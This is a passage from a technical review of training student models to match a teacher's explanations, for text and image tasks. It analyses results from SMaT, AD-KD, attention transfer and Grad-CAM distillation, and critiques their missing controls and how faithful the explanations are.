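The alignment loss gained 7.9 points with 250 examples and 9.2, its largest gain, with 1,000. The gain then fell to 2.9 points with 4,000 examples and 0.6 with 16,000, at which point Pruthi and colleagues describe the benefit as gone. Attention regularisation also gained most with 1,000 examples.

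Interpolating between the scores on a logarithmic scale gives the amount of extra data needed to match the benefit of the links. With 250 examples and the links, the student did about as well as it would have with 590 examples and no explanations. With 1,000 examples, the equivalent was about 2,350, and with 4,000 it was about 6,250. Adding the links therefore helped as much as more than doubling the data at the two smaller sizes, but only as much as multiplying it by about 1.6 at 4,000.

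This decline fits the theory that, with enough examples, a student learns from the labels what explanations would have taught it. The decline is less likely to come from a lack of room for improvement, because the student still scored only 61.6 with 16,000 examples. However, a BERT student may be unable to match this teacher much more closely.

The teacher's links are weaker evidence of how it reached an answer than attributions are. The teacher learned to produce the links as a second output alongside the answer, and may not use them when it answers. Linking "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" would also help almost any student read the passage, whichever teacher it was imitating. The reported comparison does not include random links, so it cannot separate the value of these links from the effect of the added loss.

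In sentiment analysis, the benefit of attention highlights did not clearly fall with more data. For BERT-base, attention regularisation gave gains of 2.4 points at 1,000 reviews and 2.6 at 2,000, and multitask learning gave gains of 2.4 at 4,000 and 1.7 at 8,000. The highlights removed 28% of disagreements at 1,000 reviews and 33% at 8,000. The benefit of integrated gradients fell more clearly, as expected, from 1.1 points at 1,000 reviews to 0.3 at 8,000. The experiment stopped at 8,000 reviews, so it does not show how much data it would take for the benefit of attention highlights to disappear.

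### Comparison with sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can also score highlights without training a student, by deleting words and running the teacher again. Let $f_T(x)$ be the teacher's probability for its own answer on the full text, $f_T(e)$ its probability for that answer when it reads only the highlighted tokens, and $f_T(x \setminus e)$ its probability when those tokens are missing. Two common scores are

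$$\text{sufficiency} = f_T(x) - f_T(e), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_T(x) - f_T(x \setminus e),$$

averaged over many texts. A good highlight has low sufficiency, because the highlighted words are enough for the teacher to keep its answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the teacher loses confidence without them.

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much their sentiment teacher's predicted probability fell, on average, when it was given only the highlighted words and when those words were removed. LIME did best on both measures, with the smallest drop in the first case (0.06) and the largest in the second (0.32). If the teacher gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, drops of that size would leave 0.89 with the highlighted words alone and 0.63 without them. Attention scored 0.11 and 0.28, and random highlights scored 0.29 and 0.04.

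Kendall's τ between the student-based rankings and the rankings from these two scores averages 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order. It ranges from about zero, for BERT-large with attention regularisation, to 0.76, between sufficiency and the plain BiLSTM's ranking. Much of the disagreement comes from LIME. Attention, layer conductance and integrated gradients rank just below LIME on both scores, and these three methods helped students most.

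Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's success to its method, which fits a linear model to copies of the review with words missing. The two scores then test it on the same kind of text. These texts are unlike anything in the teacher's training data, so a change in the teacher's probability may reflect the strange input as well as the importance of the deleted words.

LIME's highlights could be accurate and still teach poorly. A word may strongly affect the teacher's verdict on one review but rarely occur in others. Highlighting that word earns a good result on the two deletion scores, but a student gains only from words or patterns that it will meet again. Pruthi and colleagues looked at a few examples and found that attention and integrated gradients marked phrases that convey the review's sentiment, which are more likely to recur. They did not test this explanation directly.

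Other ways of judging explanations also disagree with student-based tests. Hong and Roth found that, for attributions put into template sentences, gains measured with a language-model judge had a weak or negative rank correlation with the gains of trained students. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that the automated results of Pruthi and colleagues differ significantly from those of their own human study, which a later section covers.

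### Later experiments with text models

The closest repetition is in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022). It uses the same review dataset, but the teacher and the students are all ELECTRA-small, a small transformer. The teacher is right on 91% of the students' test reviews. The table gives the median simulation accuracy of five students for each explanation method. (The paper's main contribution is an explainer that learns to teach, which the next section covers.)

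| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient norm | 81.7 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |

Attention was again the most useful explanation, at least with 1,000 reviews or more. Integrated gradients, which was second-best for the BERT-base student of Pruthi and colleagues, raised accuracy with 500 reviews but lowered it with 1,000 and 2,000. As the dataset grew, the gain from attention over all layers rose from 1.3 points to 5.2, and last-layer attention went from slightly harmful to the most useful of these explanations.

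Several differences in the set-up could account for this. The students received scores for every token instead of a highlight of the top 10%. The explanation loss had a weight of 5 for attention but only 0.2 for the gradient methods, which had worked better with smaller weights, so the methods did not influence training equally. The students trained without explanations also had far more room to improve. With 2,000 reviews, they agreed with their teacher on 84.8% of the test set, compared with 92.6% for BERT-base in the earlier experiment. The comparison also did not include random attributions.

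*Learning to Scaffold* also trains students to imitate a model that predicts how good a translation is, and measures the correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's. With 4,200 examples, the correlation was 0.77 without explanations, 0.85 with gradient norm, 0.82 with attention over all layers and 0.71 with integrated gradients. Last-layer attention made no difference. Gradient norm helped here but did almost nothing for film reviews in either study, so a ranking of attributions from sentiment analysis is a poor guide to which ones will help on another text task.

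These students learned only from the teacher's predictions and explanations. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether attributions still help a student that also receives gold labels and the teacher's full probabilities, as in ordinary distillation. The teacher was BERT-base, and the student was a BERT with six layers instead of twelve. They computed the teacher's attributions for every possible answer, not only the one it chose, and trained the student so that its attributions would match. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and scored the student against gold labels, not on agreement with the teacher.

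The average over the eight tasks rose from 81.6 to 83.4 on the development sets and from 78.6 to 79.6 on the test sets. More than half of the test improvement came from CoLA, a task on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 42.3 to 47.0. The other seven tasks improved by about 0.6 points on average. On SST-2, which uses sentences from film reviews, the test score fell from 92.0 to 91.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that these sentences are so short that the student can already learn which words matter from the teacher's probabilities.

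The larger improvement on the development sets may be partly due to tuning. Wu and colleagues tried several values for the weight of the attribution loss and the number of embedding dimensions to keep, two settings that ordinary distillation doesn't have. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, but used a single step along the path from baseline to input to save computation. With one step, the formula reduces to the gradient at the input multiplied by the difference between input and baseline, which is close to gradient × input. Using up to eight steps made the results fluctuate without a clear improvement.

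*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) proposes a similar loss for compact text classifiers. It matches the classifier's integrated gradients to attributions from an external source and trains the classifier on gold labels.

Wu and colleagues include no student trained to match random or shuffled attributions in their loss-by-loss comparison or their table of main results. Their student gained an average of one point on the test sets, less than the 1.3 points that the plain BiLSTM gained from random highlights even with 8,000 reviews. Their student is a pretrained BERT, which is probably less sensitive to an arbitrary second loss, but without a random or shuffled control, part of the improvement could come from the extra loss rather than the content of the teacher's attributions.

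## Explanations optimised to teach a student

The attribution methods in the previous section are fixed, and training a student only measures how useful their explanations are. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues turned that measurement into a training objective. Their method in *Learning to Scaffold*, Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), leaves the teacher unchanged and adjusts the explainer, the component that computes attributions from the teacher, until students copy the teacher better. (In education, scaffolding is the support a teacher adds to help a learner.)

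### Two nested optimisations

Let $\theta$ stand for the student's weights and $\phi$ for the explainer's adjustable parameters. For a given explainer, the student minimises a familiar sum on its training inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta, \phi).$$

The first term penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's outputs, and the second is the KL divergence between their explanations. This is the inner optimisation. The outer one looks for the explainer whose students do best on held-out inputs:

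$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}^{\text{held-out}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}^{\text{train}}(\theta, \phi).$$

SMaT computes the held-out loss without giving the student explanations, so hiding the label in them would do little to lower that loss. Fernandes and colleagues point to an earlier design by Treviso and Martins, in which the student read the explanations at test time. The explainer sometimes learned a code that gave away the label, such as marking only punctuation.

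Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a whole student for every small change to the explainer. SMaT instead alternates between the two. The student takes one gradient step on its training loss and keeps the result. It then takes a trial step from the new weights,

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}(\theta, \phi),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The algorithm computes the held-out loss at $\theta'$, adjusts $\phi$ to lower it, and discards $\theta'$. Fernandes and colleagues found that the trial step made training more stable.

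The chain rule shows what the explainer learns from this. Only the explanation term in the student's loss depends on $\phi$, so

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}^{\text{held-out}}(\theta')}{\partial \phi} = -\eta\beta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi}\Big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta, \phi)\cdot g\Big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the held-out loss at $\theta'$, treated as a constant. Lowering the held-out loss therefore means making the two gradients point in more similar directions. When the student then changes its weights to match the explanation, the same change makes it agree more with the teacher on new inputs. The calculation needs second derivatives, and it credits an explanation only for its effect on the very next step. An explanation that pays off after a hundred steps gets no credit for that.

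The formula in the paper takes the held-out inputs from the test set, which would make the comparison with other explainers unfair. This is probably only loose notation, because the film-review data include a separate development set, and the function that trains an explainer in the released code (*learning scaffold*) takes a validation set as well as a training set. But even with separate data, SMaT uses the teacher's outputs on extra inputs, while the fixed explainers have no parameters to tune on them. A closer comparison would use the same inputs to pick the best single layer of attention.

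### A weighted sum of attention heads

SMaT could adjust any explainer with differentiable parameters, but Fernandes and colleagues tried only one, built from the teacher's attention. In a transformer, each attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ from one token with a key vector from every token, and the dot products become attention weights. The explainer averages these raw dot products over all $L$ queries, which gives head $h$ a vector $s^h$ with one score per token. It then combines the heads:

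$$\lambda = \mathrm{sparsemax}(\phi), \qquad s^h_j = \Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} q_i^h\Big)\cdot k_j^h, \qquad e = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h s^h\Big),$$

where $k_j^h$ is the head's key vector for token $j$ and $s^h_j$ is that token's score. The learned part is tiny. It has one parameter per head, which makes 48 for the film-review teacher and 144 for the translation model. All heads start with equal weight, so SMaT begins as the fixed "attention, all layers" explainer.

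Sparsemax maps the parameters to the closest list of non-negative weights that sum to one. For example, it turns (1.0, 0.6, 0.1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas softmax would give about (0.48, 0.32, 0.20). Sparsemax can therefore drop a head completely, and after training only a small subset of heads had any weight. The layers these heads came from varied, with opposite patterns for images and translations.

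### Results on three tasks

The largest gains came on IMDb film reviews. With 500 reviews, SMaT raised agreement with the teacher from 81.7% to 91.5%, while integrated gradients raised it only to 83.0%. SMaT's gain was 9.1 points with 1,000 reviews and 8.0 with 2,000. Last-layer attention, the best fixed explainer at 2,000 reviews, needed all 2,000 to reach the score SMaT reached with 500.

However, this teacher is 91% accurate, so a student could reach 91% agreement by learning the task alone. Almost all of the gain with 500 reviews could therefore come from learning the task. With 2,000 reviews, agreement was 92.8%, so the student must have repeated at least about a fifth of the teacher's mistakes.

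The other tasks were CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and the translation-quality task from the previous section. The table gives the median result of five students. For CIFAR-100, this is the percentage of answers that match the teacher's, and for translation, it is the correlation with the teacher's scores.

| Explainer | CIFAR-100, 2,250 images | 4,500 | 9,000 | Translation, 2,100 examples | 4,200 | 8,400 |
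|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gradient norm | 81.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gradient × input | 80.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.2 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Attention, all layers | 82.5 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Attention, last layer | 82.3 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
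| SMaT | 83.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

On CIFAR-100, SMaT gained 1.9 points with 2,250 images and 0.8 with 9,000. Most of this gain was possible without optimising the explainer. Weighting all heads equally gained 1.4 points with 2,250 images and was within 0.1 points of SMaT with 9,000. The students also trained on images from the teacher's training set, so they probably had fewer of its errors to learn from.

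On translations, SMaT raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.86 with 4,200 examples. Its advantage over equal weights was 0.04 at that size but less than 0.01 with 2,100 or 8,400 examples. Gradient norm did slightly better than SMaT with 8,400. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to which language pairs happened to be in the samples. Gradient norm was less reliable than SMaT. With 4,200 examples, the lower quartile of its five students was 0.71, well below the median without explanations.

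Fernandes and colleagues write that gradient-based explainers always made students worse on this task, which is true of gradient × input and integrated gradients but not of gradient norm. The same sentence appears in an earlier preprint whose table has no row for gradient norm, so they probably forgot to update it when they added the row.

The way they processed the scores may explain why the two signed methods did so badly. They applied softmax to the scores, which gives large negative values almost no weight. A mistranslated word that lowers the predicted quality would get a negative score and so would hardly appear in the explanation, even if it was the main reason for a poor rating. Gradient norm has no sign and avoids this problem. Fernandes and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor results of fixed explainers, which is that they did not keep only the top-scoring tokens as Pruthi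 and colleagues did. (A later section compares the two studies' results for integrated gradients.)

### What the sparse weights contribute

Fernandes and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with 4,200 examples to test the effect of normalisation. Replacing sparsemax with softmax lowered SMaT's correlation from 0.86 to 0.74, below the 0.77 for students trained without explanations. A function intermediate between the two gave 0.72, and no normalisation gave 0.80.

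This result may not mean that the teacher's explanation must come from a few well-chosen heads, because softmax did similar damage to the fixed explainer that averages all heads, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.73. Equal parameters become equal weights under either function, so the teacher's explanations should have been the same in both cases. The student's side did change, because the student produces its own explanation from its own attention heads, with weights that it learns and normalises with the same function.

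Sparsemax probably helps because the student can use a few heads to match the explanation and leave the others free for the task. With softmax, every head keeps some weight, so the explanation loss acts on all 144 heads. The ablation changed the teacher's and student's explainers together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity in the teacher's explainer.

The student's explainer uses attention whatever the teacher's explainer is, which also complicates the comparison between methods. It may put gradient targets at a disadvantage, as attention regularisation may have done in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues. Gradient norm still succeeded on translations, so this disadvantage is not always decisive, but SMaT's lead over gradient methods still depends partly on the students using attention. Its lead over equal attention weights is better evidence for the optimisation, since both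 methods use attention for teacher and student.

### Agreement with people

Fernandes and colleagues then checked whether explanations that teach well also resemble human ones. They applied the SMaT explainer trained with 1,000 IMDb reviews to another collection of film reviews, in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label. The AUC for identifying these words, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.73 for SMaT, 0.68 for equal weights on all heads, 0.65 for gradient norm and 0.53 for integrated gradients. The best single head reached 0.75, but finding it required the human highlights, which SMaT never used.

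The advantage was smaller for translations, where people had marked the words with errors. SMaT scored 0.66 on the source sentences and 0.60 on the translations, and gradient norm scored 0.67 and 0.59.

No human highlights exist for CIFAR-100, so three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom Fernandes and colleagues knew, and they saw the explanations unnamed and in random order. SMaT came first, equal attention weights second, and the two signed gradient methods shared the last two places. Gradient norm was not among the options. Three people are too few to say much about how others would rank the explanations.

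### A useful explanation may not be a faithful one

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the teacher reaches its output. SMaT instead optimises explanations for how well they help a student learn. Explanations that match the features people highlight may still be unfaithful, because people would not mark a shortcut that the teacher relies on.

SMaT's explainer can only reweight attention scores that the teacher already computes, which limits how far an explanation can stray from the teacher's computation. But those scores depend on queries and keys, while an attention head affects the teacher's output through a third set of vectors, its values. Suppose a head gives damning words high scores, but later layers don't use its output. Those scores could be excellent highlights for a student, and SMaT could give the head a large weight, even though removing the head would not change any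 of the teacher's answers.

The held-out loss can't detect this, because it measures only how closely the student matches the teacher's outputs. It would also reward an explainer for highlighting words that make the task easier for a student to learn, even if this teacher doesn't use them. Removing the selected heads from the teacher, or applying the deletion tests from the previous section, would give more direct evidence of faithfulness. Fernandes and colleagues themselves advise caution in judging explanations by simulation alone.

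None of this is a problem if an experimenter only wants a better student, but it is a problem if someone reads the explanation to find out why the teacher gave an answer.

### Successors with written explanations

More recent work applies the idea to language models, which write their explanations as text. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters to explain the solutions of maths and coding problems. The teacher receives each problem with its correct solution and writes the steps between them. Its reward is

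$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is high when a student model given the problem and the explanation assigns a high probability to the solution. An explanation could achieve this by repeating the solution, so the second term penalises steps that the student finds improbable when given only the problem. SMaT needs no such penalty because its student never receives the explanation at test time. The reward also doesn't require SMaT's trial update, since the student's weights stay fixed while it processes the explanation.

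Cetin and colleagues checked whether the reward predicts learning. They had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem before its reinforcement learning, sorted the explanations by reward into 16 datasets, and trained a student on each. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's performance was above 0.89.

After training on the optimised explanations for 17,000 problems, students of the same size as the teacher averaged 49.5% on three tests of maths and science, compared with 46.6% after training on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. With 1,000 problems, the averages were 47.4% and 42.4%. The main results don't include a student trained on the solutions alone, so they don't measure how much explanations help. The students are also trained towards the correct solution, not the teacher's own behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test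 whether the explanations are faithful to the teacher.

*Sherpa* (2026) trains a tutor using the improvement a student model shows after a conversation with the tutor. The student can still see the conversation during the test, so the improvement may not last once the conversation is removed.

Other researchers have tried to make a model's explanations more informative about the model itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) defines a useful explanation as one that helps an outside observer predict the model on related inputs, and derives a training objective from that definition. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a similar reward. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning on one question and predicts the first model's answer to an altered version. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction.

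Some questions contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the altered version left it out. Training raised the simulator's score by 35 points on detecting whether the cue had influenced the answer, but raised its accuracy on more general alterations by only 2 points. The improvement from training on cues in favour of an answer did not carry over to cues that argue against one.

This reward is closer to a test of faithfulness than SMaT's, because it measures how well the simulator predicts what the model would do if the input changed. For the general alterations, Hase and Potts also kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by knowing the subject. But their training changes the model being explained, while SMaT keeps its teacher fixed.

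The benefit can also depend on how strong the reader of the explanation is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests two language models trained to explain their own behaviour, using five simulators of varying strength. The explanations helped the weak simulators predict the models' behaviour but misled the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

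## Image models trained to match a teacher's saliency maps

Researchers usually train image models to match a teacher's explanations in order to compress a network. The student already learns from the teacher's full probabilities, and often from gold labels too, so the relevant gain is the improvement over distillation alone. Most studies measure this gain in accuracy on gold labels.

None of the four main studies in this section trained a student on random or shuffled maps. Pruthi and colleagues found that random highlights raised one text student's score by 4.7 points, so part of any gain below may be unrelated to what the maps contain.

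### Attention transfer

The approach grew out of attention transfer. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) train a student to produce maps similar to its teacher's at several depths. To make each map, they square the activations in a convolutional layer's output and sum the squares at each position, so the map is bright wherever the layer responds strongly. These maps have little to do with the attention weights of a transformer.

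Such a map is an explanation only in a loose sense, because it doesn't depend on any class and later layers may ignore a region that this layer responds to strongly.

The table shows percentage test error on CIFAR-10 for two families of network, NIN and WRN. Each figure is the median of five runs with different seeds.

| Teacher and student | Labels only | Attention transfer | Distillation | Both |
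|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide NIN, thin NIN | 9.38 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| WRN-16-2, WRN-16-1 | 8.77 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 |
| WRN-40-1, WRN-16-1 | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 |

Attention transfer lowered the error by an average of 0.57 percentage points compared with training on labels alone. Adding it to distillation lowered the error by an average of only 0.22 points, or 22 of the 10,000 test images, and one student got slightly worse. Matching every activation instead of the summed map helped all four students less than attention transfer did, although the full activations contain far more information.

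Zagoruyko and Komodakis also matched gradients with respect to the input, which are closer to an explanation in the usual sense. This lowered a small network's error from 13.5% to 12.1%. But without a teacher, penalising large gradients lowered it to 12.5%, and requiring a mirrored image to have a mirrored gradient lowered it to 11.8%. These are single runs, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from smoother or more regular gradients and not from the teacher's gradients in particular.

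### Adding Grad-CAM maps to distillation

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, measured the student's agreement with the teacher as well as its accuracy. Their loss is the ordinary distillation loss plus $\lambda$ times the cosine map loss described earlier. The teacher's and student's maps both explain the class the teacher predicts, even if the student predicts another. The loss contains no gold labels, although the researchers used labelled validation images to choose $\lambda$ and the temperature.

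The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The teacher was a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy, and the student was the smaller ResNet-18. The experiments tested learning from limited data by training the student on only 50 or 200 images per class, about 4% and 16% of the training set. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then agreement with the teacher, both in per cent.

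| Training | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 23.3 / 24.8 | 47.0 / 50.2 | 69.8 / 76.8 |
| Attention transfer | 38.3 / 41.1 | 54.7 / 59.0 | 69.7 / 74.9 |
| Distillation | 49.8 / 55.5 | 63.1 / 71.9 | 71.8 / 81.2 |
| Distillation and Grad-CAM | 54.9 / 61.7 | 64.1 / 73.2 | 71.8 / 81.6 |

With 50 images per class, the maps raised agreement by 6.2 points over distillation alone. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale, a student without maps would need about 85 images per class to reach the same agreement. The gain fell to 1.3 points with 200 images per class and 0.4 points with all the images, as the theory of extra information predicts.

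Most of the 6.2-point rise in agreement could come from better object recognition, since accuracy rose by 5.1 points. Two models agree when both are right or both give the same wrong answer, and they cannot both be right more often than the student is right. Agreement minus accuracy is therefore the minimum share of images on which the student repeats the teacher's mistake. With 50 images per class, this minimum rose from 5.7% to 6.8% of test images, and with the full data it rose from 9.4% to 9.8%. So the student may have learned a little about this teacher's errors from the maps, but some errors are shared just because the photographs are hard. Even the student trained on all the gold labels repeated the teacher's mistake on at least 7.0% of images.

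The maps contributed much less than the teacher's probabilities did. In a separate test with 50 images per class, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained the student on gold labels and to match the teacher's maps for all classes, without using the teacher's probabilities. The student reached 35.0% accuracy, compared with 23.3% for labels alone and 49.8% for distillation. Accuracy was still 32.2% when the maps were shrunk from 7 × 7 cells to 2 × 2, so most of the benefit did not depend on fine detail.

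The researchers also tested B-cos networks, which are designed so that each output is a weighted sum of the input. The weights change with the image and serve as its explanation. With 50 images per class, training the student to match the teacher's input weights raised agreement between the two from 38.4% with distillation alone to 48.4%. But distillation alone was a weak baseline here, and CAT-KD, an earlier method that matches class activation maps, reached 59.8%.

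None of these figures are reported with the spread between seeds, and every limited-data experiment used the same random selection of images. The larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance because they recur with different teachers and distillation methods, but a change of 0.4 points could be noise.

### Does the student inherit the teacher's reasons?

On ordinary test images, a student can agree with its teacher while using different parts of the picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore used Waterbirds-100, a dataset for training models to tell land birds from waterbirds. Every land bird in the training set appears on a land background and every waterbird on water. The bird and the background predict the label equally well, so the labels don't show which to use.

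Their teacher was a ResNet-50 that they had trained in an earlier study to use the bird and ignore the background. It was right on 99.0% of test images with matching backgrounds but only 61.2% of those with swapped backgrounds, so it had only partly learned to ignore them. The table gives results for four types of student on the swapped images.

| Student | Accuracy, distillation | Accuracy, with maps | Agreement, distillation | Agreement, with maps |
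|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

The maps raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points and agreement by 9 to 12. These gains are better evidence than the ImageNet gains that the student learned the teacher's reasons, because a student could have learned the training task better and still relied on the background. The maps supplied the missing information about which feature to use, as the annotations for the grey squares did in Decoy MNIST.

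However, accuracy stayed below the 50% that guessing would give. The students still followed the background more often than the bird.

Because there are only two classes, the source of the improvement can be worked out from accuracy and agreement. Out of every 100 swapped images, the teacher classified about 61 correctly. Of those, the ConvNeXt student also got about 19 right after distillation alone and 29 with the maps. Of the 39 images that the teacher got wrong, the student got 37 wrong without the maps and 35 or 36 with them. All of the gain in agreement came from images that the teacher classified correctly. The large overlap in errors doesn't show that the student copied the teacher's mistakes, because a student that always followed the background would get every swapped image wrong, including those 39.

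The tuning also favoured the maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on validation images that included swapped backgrounds. They tried two temperatures for distillation alone but eight combinations of temperature and $\lambda$ with the maps, which gave them more chances to find settings that suited the swapped backgrounds when using the maps. An even simpler comparison would be a fixed map, bright in the centre. If the birds are mostly near the middle, such a map might steer the student away from the background without any help from the teacher.

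Training for longer and blending pairs of training images also raised agreement on the swapped images. More thorough distillation may therefore provide some of the same benefit as the maps.

### Other architectures and precomputed maps

The map loss compares only explanations, so the student can have a different structure from the teacher. When a B-cos DenseNet-169 taught a B-cos ResNet-18, matching maps raised agreement by 8.8 points with 50 images per class and 1.0 with all of ImageNet. With a small vision transformer as the student, agreement rose from 70.1% to 71.8% on the full data and accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3%. (A later section covers a controlled comparison of student designs from 2026.)

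The map loss also changed the transformer's explanations. The transformer cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. After ordinary distillation, its maps changed as the image shifted, returning to a similar pattern every 16 pixels. With the map loss, the pattern recurred every four pixels, as it did for the teacher. This is weaker evidence of copying than the gain in agreement, because the loss directly trains the student to produce maps like the teacher's.

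The maps also helped when the student trained on unrelated pictures. A student trained to imitate an ImageNet teacher using only photographs of scenes agreed with it on 16.7% of ImageNet test images with distillation alone, and on 22.1% when the maps were added.

Computing a new map for every altered copy of an image takes time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested a faster version in which the teacher processes each image only once. During training, they cropped or flipped the stored map along with the image and reused the stored predictions. The altered map is only approximate, because the teacher might explain a cropped image differently.

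| DenseNet-169 to ResNet-18, agreement | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, fresh predictions | 40.2 | 55.6 | 78.8 |
| Distillation, stored predictions | 35.7 | 54.5 | 75.2 |
| Stored predictions and maps | 41.7 | 58.3 | 76.4 |
| Fresh predictions and maps | 49.0 | 60.7 | 79.8 |

When the teacher's predictions were stored, adding stored saliency maps raised the student's agreement with the teacher at every dataset size. With limited data, this combination also produced higher agreement than running the teacher again for fresh predictions without maps, but with all the images the fresh predictions worked better.

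### Integrated gradients laid over the images

Hernandez and colleagues put the explanation into the training images instead of into the loss. Their teacher was MobileNetV2, a compact network with 2.2 million parameters and 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They made the student by removing layers from the end of this network, which left 543,000 parameters, a compression factor of 4.1.

They computed the teacher's integrated gradients for the correct class of each training image and summed their absolute values over the three colour channels. Each time they used a map, they raised its values to a random power between 1 and 2, which dims the weaker regions, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They laid maps over only 10% of the images.

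Their ablation separates distillation, attention transfer and these overlays. The first column of figures shows the mean of ten runs on all the training data. The second shows the mean of 60 runs, each on a random 80% of the data.

| Training | Accuracy, 10 runs | Accuracy, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.18 | 90.05 |
| Attention transfer | 91.16 | |
| Overlays | 91.35 | |
| Attention transfer and overlays | 91.46 | |
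| Distillation | 91.62 | 90.65 |
| Distillation and attention transfer | 91.75 | |
| Distillation and overlays | 92.02 | 91.29 |
| All three | 91.86 | 90.89 |

Adding overlays to distillation gained 0.40 points in the ten-run comparison and 0.64 in the larger one. The 1.1-point improvement that Hernandez and colleagues emphasise is the difference between the best run with overlays and the best run without any distillation. Their significance tests also use the undistilled student as the baseline. Still, the reported spread over 60 runs implies a standard error of about 0.08 points for the 0.64-point gain, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

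Attention transfer made no difference to a student trained on labels, raised a distilled student's score by 0.13 points, and lowered the score when combined with distillation and overlays.

Hernandez and colleagues tried six overlay rates, and only their chosen rate of 10% produced a best run that beat the best run of distillation alone. The best run reached 92.58% accuracy at a 10% rate, 92.28% at 9%, and 92.29% without overlays. The sharp peak at 10% is probably noise in the best-run figures. They say they chose settings on validation images, but their search tables list test accuracies, so they may have chosen the rate using the test set.

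Distillation was also weak in this experiment, because the loss weighted the teacher's probabilities at only 0.01 and the gold labels at 0.99. The overlays might add less to a student that relied more on those probabilities.

In a comparison of best runs, overlays helped distilled students compressed 2 to 29 times, but lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points in those compressed 55 times or more. Very small networks may not have the capacity to handle both plain and blended images.

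*Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a shorter paper on the same method, claims that the overlays ensure the student focuses on the same features as the teacher. The ablation doesn't test this. Blending a picture with a bright pattern is a form of data augmentation, which can make a network more robust whatever the pattern shows. Overlaying each picture with another picture's map would help separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of highlighting the teacher's features.

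One of the tests measures copying, though Hernandez and colleagues present it as a test of generalisation. They ran the students on 3,537 ImageNet pictures, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, that the teacher had classified correctly, so a student's accuracy on them is the same as its agreement with the teacher. Accuracy was 85.0% after distillation and 85.7% with overlays, a difference of about 26 pictures between single models. The test leaves out the teacher's errors, which would reveal most about copying.

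### Depth estimation

Sun and colleagues extend map matching from classification to distance estimation, using a radar and camera network. When the student already learned from the teacher's distance estimates, adding the maps reduced the average error by 0.078 metres, or 3.7%.

Sun and colleagues report one result for each combination, without repeating runs with different random seeds. The map loss affected the error slightly more than two other design choices. Replacing the part of the network that combines radar and camera features changed the error by up to 0.034 metres, and adding a small module to the decoder reduced it by 0.053 metres.

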